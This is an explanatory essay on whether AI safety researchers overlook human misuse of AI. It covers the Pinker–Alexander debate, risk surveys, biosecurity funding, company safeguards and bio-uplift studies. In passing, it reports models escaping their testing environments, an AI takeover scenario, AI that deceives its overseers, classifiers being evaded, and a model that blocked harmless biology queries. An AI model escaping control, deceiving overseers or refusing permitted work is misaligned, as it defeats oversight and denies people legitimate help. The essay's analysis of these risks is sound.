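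The best-known recent critic of this kind is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most doomer scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paper clip machine. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, he does take three risks seriously: bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that lack restraints. He argues that talk of doomsday does nothing to reduce these risks, but that careful safety engineering would, if combined with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

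Bioterrorism and most cyberattacks are human misuse, but the danger from unrestrained agents is different. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their testing environments, though nobody had told them to. Those were small losses of control, and doomers fear larger ones. Pinker and the doomers therefore agree about more of the dangers than the word "preposterous" suggests. They differ mainly over how much harm unrestrained agents could do.

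### How Pinker and Alexander came to argue

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, one of the most widely read Rationalist blogs. On September 20, 2026, he challenged Pinker on X to a public debate because some of Pinker's social media posts had annoyed him. He accused Pinker of calling people like him paranoid. He also accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that they feared AI only because they were male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy, and that their beliefs were insensitive to people worried about nearer risks from AI.

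Pinker turned the debate down six days later in the open letter. He wrote that debates reward zingers and reduce a complex issue to two sides, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Alexander soon replied on his blog. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one so he could read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. Pinker published a much longer answer on November 23.

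Much of the exchange is about whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep growing and whether a clever machine would want power, and less of it is about misuse. Alexander is also not among the most pessimistic members of the community. ITHome reports that in June 2026 he put the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, down from 33% in 2023, and that he wants better safety research and international agreements to slow AI down.

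### Who releases the virus?

Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the most frightening page of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI finds humanity in its way and, in mid-2030, releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. Drones then kill the few survivors.

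A famous doomer scenario ends with an AI releasing engineered pathogens for its own reasons, without any human asking it to, so it isn't evidence of concern about misuse. A defender who answers the charge by pointing to pathogens has to show that the community also worries about people releasing them.

*AI 2027* briefly covers misuse by terrorists and would-be autocrats, though neither group is responsible for the ending in which everyone dies. Long before that ending, a weaker model is already good enough to help terrorists design bioweapons, and the company that built it assures the government that it will refuse malicious requests. In the other ending, people keep control of the AI, which gives a small committee of officials and company executives enormous power.

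The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) makes a different complaint in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. He says that in his experience AI researchers don't think very hard about how AI would kill people, and assume that something clever enough would find a way. His own answer is bioweapons. He imagines a nihilistic teenager using AI to design a virus and ordering it from a grey-market laboratory, or a swarm of rogue agents releasing one as a way of cheating on a test.

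The virus would kill the same people in both stories, and some precautions would help in both. A laboratory that checks its orders, for example, could stop either the teenager or the agents. Other precautions help in only one case. Making an AI more obedient would restrain the agents but help the teenager. People who work on AI training therefore have to decide which culprit is more likely, but people who work on laboratory security don't.

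### Pinker's earlier view of bioterrorism

Pinker now ranks bioterrorism higher among threats than he used to. In the chapter on existential threats in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he suggested that the danger of bioterrorism might be largely imaginary. He argued that germs make poor weapons because they can infect the side that uses them, that nobody can predict whether an outbreak will spread or die out, and that terrorists want a spectacle more than a high death toll.

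People who worked on catastrophic risks objected at the time. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that Pinker was "quick to dismiss" future catastrophes and caricatured people who worried about them as Luddites. *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, by the philosopher Émile Torres, claimed to find misleading statements, problematic quotations or selective evidence in almost every paragraph it examined. Torres later became one of effective altruism's harshest critics, so the objections did not come only from the movement's loyalists.

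ITHome reports that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. Those are good reasons to worry more about bioterrorism in 2026 than in 2018, so it would be unfair to hold his old view against his new one. But engineered pathogens are an awkward example of a sensible concern that doomers missed, because some of them were defending that concern against Pinker in 2018.

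### What LessWrong readers feared

Alexander also collected some of the oldest evidence on what Rationalists feared. Under the name Yvain, he ran an annual survey of LessWrong's readers, in which he asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In 2011, 17.8% of the 1,090 respondents chose a bioengineered pandemic and 16.5% chose "unfriendly AI", the forum's phrase for superintelligence with the wrong aims. A year later, 23% of the 1,195 respondents chose the pandemic and 13.5% chose AI, which had fallen behind environmental collapse at 14.5%.

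Some readers were surprised, because Yudkowsky had founded the forum partly to interest people in AI risk. One thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), because 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of Yudkowsky's main series of essays. Another replied that if 83.5% had chosen AI, outsiders would probably have called it groupthink.

The respondents were forum readers, not safety researchers. About half of those in 2012 had never posted anything on the site, and only 39 gave their profession as AI. The wording also favoured pandemics, because a respondent who expected superintelligence after 2100 would have had to choose something other than AI, even if AI seemed the greater danger in the long run.

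The surveys still count against the idea that Rationalists worried only about rogue AI, but they are weaker evidence of concern about the misuse of AI. An engineered pandemic can begin with a laboratory accident, and people who feared a deliberate one in 2012 were thinking of a malicious biologist, not a chatbot that could advise an amateur. People connected engineered pandemics with AI misuse later, when AI systems could provide useful knowledge of biology.

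### When did AI move ahead?

Which of the two risks ranks higher depends on how many deaths a disaster must cause to count. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave probabilities for disasters of three sizes, and their ranking of the two changed with the size. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the effective altruism movement, gave estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk.

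| Who answered | Question | Engineered pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 (medians) | At least a million deaths before 2100 | 30% | 10% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 (medians) | At least a billion deaths before 2100 | 10% | 5% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 (medians) | Human extinction before 2100 | 2% | 5% |
| LessWrong readers, 2011 | Share who thought it likeliest to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100 | 17.8% | 16.5% |
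| LessWrong readers, 2012 | Share who thought it likeliest to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100 | 23% | 13.5% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 |

Pandemics rank first for every disaster that leaves survivors, while AI ranks first for extinction in 2008 and for existential catastrophe in 2020. The community may never have changed its mind, because AI already ranked first for extinction three years before LessWrong's readers ranked pandemics first for a less severe disaster.

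The participants in 2008 seem to have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Their median estimate was 5% for a billion deaths and also 5% for extinction. For an engineered pandemic, the median fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 2% for extinction, presumably because some people would likely survive a virus. *AI 2027* also assumes there would be survivors, since its AI has to send drones after the people in bunkers and submarines.

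Ord's figures are rough personal judgements, as he says, but they have shaped how effective altruists rank their causes. He put the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and the risk from engineered pandemics more than thirty times higher. He rated the risk from unaligned AI three times as high as that from engineered pandemics. A reader who took those numbers literally would worry most about unaligned AI but still treat engineered pathogens as one of the gravest dangers humanity faces.

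In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reject claims of existential risk from AI but write that effective altruism "does deserve credit for championing the cause" of pandemic preparedness. However, they object to treating AI's contribution to biological risk as an AI safety problem to be solved with methods such as alignment. They see AI as an amplifier of existing risks.

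This criticism is more precise than the charge of neglect, and it is partly fair. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not protect anyone from models without that training, whereas better disease surveillance would help whichever model an attacker used, and even if there were no attacker. But someone who accepts this criticism can still want models to refuse such requests.

### What safety researchers themselves say

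The views of forum readers and one philosopher don't show what the researchers themselves fear. Most expert surveys have asked how likely a catastrophe is, not what form it would take. Alexander (2021), in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, drew attention to an exception, the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. In August 2020, they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Their employers included MIRI, Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts and several university centres.

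The researchers judged how likely various routes to an existential catastrophe were, including deliberate misuse, war made more likely or worse by AI, and several versions of AI systems escaping human control. The main finding was that they differed a great deal over which scenario was most likely, more than they would have if the field attended only to rogue AI. Most were also very unsure of their own estimates.

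The sample mixed technical researchers with governance specialists, who probably spend more of their time on what states and companies might do. The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so its respondents were judging misuse when the public could not ask an AI system for detailed help with a virus.

Written accounts from the community's main organisations also cover misuse. A few weeks after the 2023 statement on extinction, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which sorts the dangers into malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs. Its first example of malicious use is bioterrorism. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* has separate sections on people using AI to cause mass destruction and on people using it to seize power.

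Researchers can, however, write about misuse even if they spend most of their time thinking about other dangers, so interviews are a better guide to what comes to mind first. In 2024 FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, published an account of conversations with 17 AI safety experts about how things might go wrong. Many held what the interviewer called traditional views, in which the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more opposed those views than the interviewer had expected.

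The interviews partly support the critics. Many safety researchers still describe the main threat as AI acting against people. AI researchers in general seem to have different concerns, since malicious use was the most common worry in University College London's survey and existential risk came far behind. But safety researchers can worry most about one threat without overlooking human misuse.

### Where the field's leaders want more effort

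The most recent evidence comes from the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, whose attendees gave a median 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The organisers also asked which problems should get more effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. Of the 59 attendees with published answers, 43 wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize lasting power. The mean score for this problem was +0.78. For takeover by misaligned AI the mean was −0.14, so on average attendees were slightly against more work on it.

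Using AI to seize power is misuse, although it has little in common with a terrorist making a virus. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refused orders. Someone whose AI systems could do that work would no longer need anyone's consent. A group that cared only about keeping AI obedient would have no reason to prioritize this problem.

The question was about extra effort, so the answers can't show that the field's leaders now fear a takeover by people more than one by misaligned AI. Safety researchers have worked on misaligned takeover for two decades, while hardly anyone worked on AI-enabled coups until recently. An attendee could therefore think misalignment accounts for most of the danger and still see more value in the next researcher working on human takeover.

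The memos the organisers recommended could also have swayed these answers. An eloquent memo about a neglected problem is more likely to change someone's view of what the next researcher should work on than their estimate of the probability of extinction. Even so, a large majority of a group that critics would readily call doomers said they wanted more work on a danger that comes from people.

### MIRI's view

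If the charge of overlooking human misuse fits anyone, it should fit MIRI, the institute that critics most often call doomist. Its public message is almost entirely about superintelligence. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's introduction to a podcast with MIRI's Nate Soares, describes existential risk as the idea that a superintelligence could "break containment and destroy humanity". A listener who knew the subject only from that description would assume it had nothing to do with human misuse.

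*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team, lists four sources of catastrophe: failure to control powerful AI, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers, and an authoritarian regime that makes itself permanent. The last three begin with human decisions to do harm or to fight. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, partly because a halt would keep the most dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them.

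Yudkowsky and Soares give misuse a smaller place in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A dictator or terrorist would have to make a superintelligence obey in order to misuse it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can do that with anything like present methods. They expect the dictator to die along with everyone else. They believe that worrying about who will control superintelligence assumes that the problem of controlling it has been solved.

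The argument applies only to superintelligence, so it doesn't rule out the danger from a weaker system that follows instructions and has enough biological knowledge to help a murderer. Whether MIRI's priorities are right therefore depends partly on timing. If AI can help an amateur start a pandemic years before anyone can build a system that escapes all control, misuse could cause the first catastrophe even if everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about superintelligence is true.

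## What has the community done about engineered pathogens and other misuse?

By March 2026, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in effective altruism, had made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million to prevent catastrophic pandemics, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that questions this spending, puts the total above $290 million, probably because it uses a later figure. The funder was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

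The same funder has given more to AI safety, over $300 million by 2023. *The Precipice* ranks the two risks in the same order. Still, a biosecurity budget of this size is evidence against the claim that the movement thinks about little besides rogue AI.

The budget is weaker evidence of concern about AI misuse in particular, because disease surveillance would be worth funding even without AI. Open Philanthropy gave $570,000 to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, for an early-warning system for pathogens, and about $1.4 million over three years for research on reducing the dangers of biotechnology. More recently the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, made the connection to AI explicit in a call for proposals that closed in May 2026, warning that AI "could lower barriers for bad actors pursuing novel biological weapons".

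Some money for work on misuse comes from the AI budget. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant from March 2025 to measure how a group of experts working together would do on SecureBio's virology test, for comparison with AI. The funder filed it under risks from advanced AI. Comparing the AI and biosecurity budgets therefore can't show how the money divides between misuse and misalignment, because the AI budget pays for some of both and the biosecurity budget covers outbreaks that have nothing to do with AI.

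### How company safeguards work

Much of the work on AI misuse happens inside the companies that build the models. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these promises "if-then commitments": if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have a certain protection in place. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, so the idea has backing from the community's main funder as well as from companies.

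Anthropic followed these steps when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy's threshold was a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic tested for this by having novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with Claude's help and some without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the decision that followed. It also notes that earlier uplift studies had tiny samples, such as 8 to 10 people.

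The tests did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but the model did well enough that Anthropic could no longer rule it out. The company switched on safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, a step it describes as a precaution. Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations, blocked help with such weapons. Tighter security made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a thief could use to run the model without the classifiers.

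OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow much the same sequence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and relies on early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. Both documents also cover dangers that don't require a malicious user. OpenAI's includes AI that can improve itself, and Google DeepMind's includes models that might deceive the people overseeing them.

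Outsiders can't easily tell whether one company is stricter than another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the frameworks differ substantially in how they define and test their thresholds, so two companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous. It also cites a review in which no company's report on a model met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that the commitments were "often relatively vague" and lacked extensive justification, but compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. That was a reasonable defence of a one-year-old policy, but it gets weaker each year that outsiders still can't compare the results.

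### What Anthropic caught, and what it let through

Companies can also watch for misuse after they release a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Engineers in northern Yemen had Claude write guidance software for a rocket, which they test-fired, apparently without success.

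The biology section is more ambiguous. Its five cases all involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not say that any of them intended harm. Their projects could have led to vaccines or medicines, or to more dangerous viruses and toxins. Anthropic was worried partly because some of the work had links to military or state institutions, and because the scientists used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

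The safeguards had mixed results. In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a proposal to make a virus more harmful. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service that sent it, but the operator returned within days. In another case, the classifiers kept a researcher's most worrying work off the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. In a third case, a customer of another service had one of the stronger models draft an entire grant application on viruses in about an hour, and no classifier stopped it.

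Two projects on toxins went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic says this was by design, because it had built the classifier to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons, and these projects involved trained scientists working on new compounds. The company concluded that no classifier can reliably determine a scientist's intentions, so the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to users it has vetted.

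As a precaution against misuse, Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. The block also covered harmless queries, including those from biologists who wanted help with ordinary research.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei went further, writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which had fallen short of the standard that more capable models require. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage but confuses the pause with a separate six-week delay in training the company's next model. The pause on general release has no announced end date and will last until Anthropic decides the classifiers are good enough.

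Amodei also said that SecureBio, which Open Philanthropy funded to study pathogens, and other outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a Rationalist blogger, calls this an excellent commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that the evaluators have the full access the phrase implies.

The pause may not have cost Anthropic much so far. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* repeats Amodei's phrase "costly delays" but notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its best ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delays were trivial, or that caution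 would help the business in the long run.

### Other reasons to block misuse

Even a company that didn't care about humanity's survival would have good reasons to keep terrorists from using its products. If its model helped someone start an epidemic, it could expect ruinous lawsuits and a hostile government. California law already adds to this pressure, since SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. He takes this as a sign that the company will submit one document to satisfy the law and use another in practice.

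Governments can also act directly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. A company that expects such a restriction has an incentive to show that it can police itself.

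Caution helps with hiring too. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to the leading companies because they attract certain recruits (*Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*). Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it.

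Anthropic's misuse report covers commercial concerns as well as safety. One of the seven kinds of misuse it lists is distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. That can be dangerous if the copy lacks safeguards, but it also creates a competitor. Anthropic banned the researchers in both toxin cases for using Claude from an unsupported region, so the bans are at least as clear evidence that it enforces its sales restrictions as that it stops weapons research.

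The AI safety community as a whole should not get credit for Anthropic's policies. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, according to Nolan. After the misuse report came out, Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, objected to relying on companies to "voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

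Actions taken before there was legal pressure, or by people with less commercial interest, are better evidence of what safety researchers care about. Anthropic wrote weapons thresholds into its policy two years before California passed its law, and grants for pathogen detection don't attract customers to anyone's chatbot.

### Does AI actually help people make pathogens?

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who do a task with AI's help and people who do it without. RAND, a research institute, published the best-known early exercise in 2024, using models from the summer of 2023. Several larger or more realistic studies followed:

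- *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work.
- Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much larger laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site.
- Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on computer-based biology problems.
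- Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested attack planning with a model before its release.
- Reflection, an American AI company, compared its own model with an existing Chinese one, Kimi K3, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
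| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | At most 10 novices | Basic laboratory exercise | Some sign of a benefit, but too few people to be sure |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with limited training | Plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons |
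| Reflection, 2026 | A small group of novices | Plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus | Lower scores with Reflection's model than with Kimi K3, but not significantly |

AI helps novices much more with desk-based tasks than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) draws the same contrast and calls the laboratory evidence mixed. The gap surprised people because AI systems had done so well on written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the Active Site trial's authors.

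That trial is the strongest evidence against large uplift. The organisers randomly assigned who could use AI and who had only the internet, and the people judging success didn't know which group a participant was in. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory with almost no instruction. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group had leading models with their safety classifiers turned off, so classifier refusals can't explain the result.

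So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But they found video more useful than any AI model, and their opinion of AI's help fell over the weeks.

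The figure of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues sounds far more alarming, but it comes from fewer people. For six of the eight sets of problems, the participants were ten people from non-scientific backgrounds who each answered many questions, some with AI and some without. They often did worse than the AI models alone, which suggests that they didn't know how to use the models well. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. That is a poor result for the safeguards of 2025, though it doesn't mean that anyone could have made a weapon.

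Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. Someone who has worked in a laboratory can spot an AI's mistakes and ask better questions, and needs less help to do something dangerous. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs earned 64% of the available marks for plans they made with the model's help and 37% with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable, and the trial didn't test whether the biologists could carry them out in a laboratory. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts, even though all five biology cases Anthropic reported in September involved people who already worked in science.

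Forecasters expected the Active Site trial to find much more uplift than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI and 12% of the people without it would finish the core tasks. The forecast for the people with AI was about five times the true figure.

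The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that a later trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate was 0.7%.

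Even a 0.2% chance in a single year is high for an event that could kill as many people as a major war. The estimate is also based on a trial of models from the summer of 2025, which are several generations old. Anthropic says that its models of that year were clearly too weak to meaningfully help a sophisticated user work on dangerous biology, and that it can't give the same assurance about its current ones.

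### Are the pathogen warnings exaggerated?

Some critics say the community worries too much about engineered pathogens, nearly the opposite of the charge that it neglects misuse. The Effective Altruism Forum post questioning the biosecurity budget argues that nobody knows what most experts think, because the surveys mainly reached people who were already worried.

It examines three surveys. For a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 specialists through organisations concerned with existential risk. About 42% had attended an effective altruist meetup, and the only participants with a background in synthetic biology were 12 graduate students. For a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the institute approached about 1,500 experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology, but only 46 completed the survey, which they had been told could take up to 15 hours. The 13 respondents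 to the third survey were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens, but slightly more concerned about natural ones.

The post's criticism of these samples is reasonable. People are more likely to give up 15 hours for a subject they think is important, just as people who fear AI are more likely to attend an event about it. The post calls for a large survey of virologists and biosecurity experts who were not chosen for their concern about engineered pandemics, and warns that Coefficient Giving may be badly misallocating its money if few of them share that concern.

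One commenter replied that virologists aren't especially good at judging what AI will do, and that it would be better to ask them about specific steps, such as whether a beginner could carry out a key technique. The Active Site forecasts support this. The median virologist expected 30% of the novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it, and both forecasts were further from the truth than those of the superforecasters (8% and 16%) or the biosecurity experts. With only 17 virologists, the difference could be chance, but the forecasts don't support the idea that the people who know laboratory work best would find the warnings overblown.

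The author also doubts that a pandemic could end humanity, putting the chance at about one in ten million because some people would survive almost any outbreak. Other commenters answered that the survivors might be unable to rebuild a modern economy, or that even a small chance of extinction justifies the spending because so many future lives depend on humanity surviving. Someone who rejects both arguments could still support the grants, because a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst events in history even if it wasn't existential.

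Pathogens are also not the most likely way for AI to do serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would probably cause an AI-driven event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often named critical-infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, with deliberate human weaponisation of AI lower down. This is not a strong objection to the community's work on pathogens, because the community mostly ranks dangers by how bad they could get rather than how soon they are likely to happen. Few other kinds of misuse could kill as many people as an engineered virus.

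### The dispute over open models

Other critics suspect that the warnings are meant to restrict openly released models. Companies such as Anthropic keep their weights secret and can screen every conversation. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Nobody can ban such a user or recall the model. Any rule that demands reliable safeguards against pathogens is therefore much harder for open models to meet, and the companies that sell closed models would benefit.

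In November 2025, after Anthropic reported a largely automated hacking campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people raising the alarm of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. A year later, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a related complaint about Amodei's proposals for regulation. He argued that frontier companies with armies of lawyers would end up writing the rules and shutting everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Neither man was talking specifically about pathogens, but the argument could easily be applied to rules meant to prevent their misuse.

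It is a fair reason to distrust Anthropic when the company describes its rivals as dangerous, but it explains much less about the rest of the community. The community has funded early-warning systems for outbreaks, which would be odd if its pathogen warnings were meant to suppress open models. And a trial whose senior authors included a researcher at METR, an organisation at the centre of AI safety, produced the best evidence that AI gives novices little help in the laboratory. Publishing that result weakened the case for restrictions.

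Reflection's study offers a possible compromise. The company tested whether its model would help a would-be attacker more than Kimi K3, which people could already use, rather than whether the model was safe in absolute terms. Withholding a model protects hardly anybody if an equally helpful one is already available. *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the study was small, covered a single pathogen and did not reach statistical significance.

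Even with a bigger sample, every release could pass the test while the total danger kept growing, because each model might be only slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last. A fixed threshold, like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, avoids this problem but doesn't account for what attackers can already get elsewhere. Someone has to decide how much help is too much, and must do so before release if anyone can download the model.

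## Why do many of them still put loss of control first?

A person can take engineered pathogens seriously and still think that runaway AI is the greater danger. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, puts AI that might disempower humanity in its highest priority category. One common reason for this ranking is about motive:

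1. Very few people want to kill everyone, and those few have lacked the means.
2. A misaligned system far more capable than people could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else.
3. Extinction is much worse than a disaster with survivors, because it also prevents all future generations.
4. So loss of control deserves more concern than misuse.

In the LessWrong discussion *Do any of the AI risk evaluations focus on humans*, a commenter wrote that for decades some people have had the power to destroy civilisation but none has had the will, whereas a powerful AI might have both. The commenter concluded that the dangers from people and from AI are both serious, but the contrast supports ranking loss of control higher.

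The record of restraint comes from a handful of governments, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if many more people had that power. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, but a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors could not. If only one person in a hundred million wanted to kill everyone, there would be about 80 such people.

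Some groups have come close to wanting human extinction. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began in 1987, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some trained in science. It predicted an apocalypse that would kill most of humanity. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders set out to cause that apocalypse. They bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium, and police later found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. The cult's chemical and biological attacks killed dozens and affected thousands.

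Aum's leaders expected their followers to survive, so they did not want everyone dead, but that would not have protected anyone else. They failed mainly because they weren't competent enough, and Nielsen worries that AI could "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

People can also cause a catastrophe as a side effect. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* covers reckless uses of AI as well as malicious ones, and treats war as perhaps the most worrying. A war between great powers could end very badly even if nobody in it wanted extinction.

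The argument from motive is therefore stronger for extinction than for disasters in general. It also depends on the premise that a powerful AI would seek control, which many critics deny.

### Do governments already have misuse covered?

Another argument is that existing institutions do less about loss of control than about other threats. Police forces, intelligence agencies and public health bodies already try to stop terrorists and contain outbreaks, but no comparable institution exists to deal with an AI that escapes its operators. An extra researcher might therefore achieve more by working on loss of control.

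Nielsen doesn't think existing institutions will be enough, but he calls this kind of reply the best sceptical response to his fears. People could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and use AI to help with the defence. He expects this to work well at first, but to fail if AI's capabilities improve faster than institutions can adapt.

Aum is a discouraging precedent because it was a large organisation with property abroad and still carried out several attacks. Someone working alone, with an AI adviser instead of accomplices, would be harder to notice.

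Some misuse would also come from governments. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a talk based on research at OpenAI, points out that militaries have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. A national police force offers little protection against its own government. AI-enabled human takeover is even more neglected. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* lists three organisations that do most of the work on such dangers, and some scattered efforts elsewhere.

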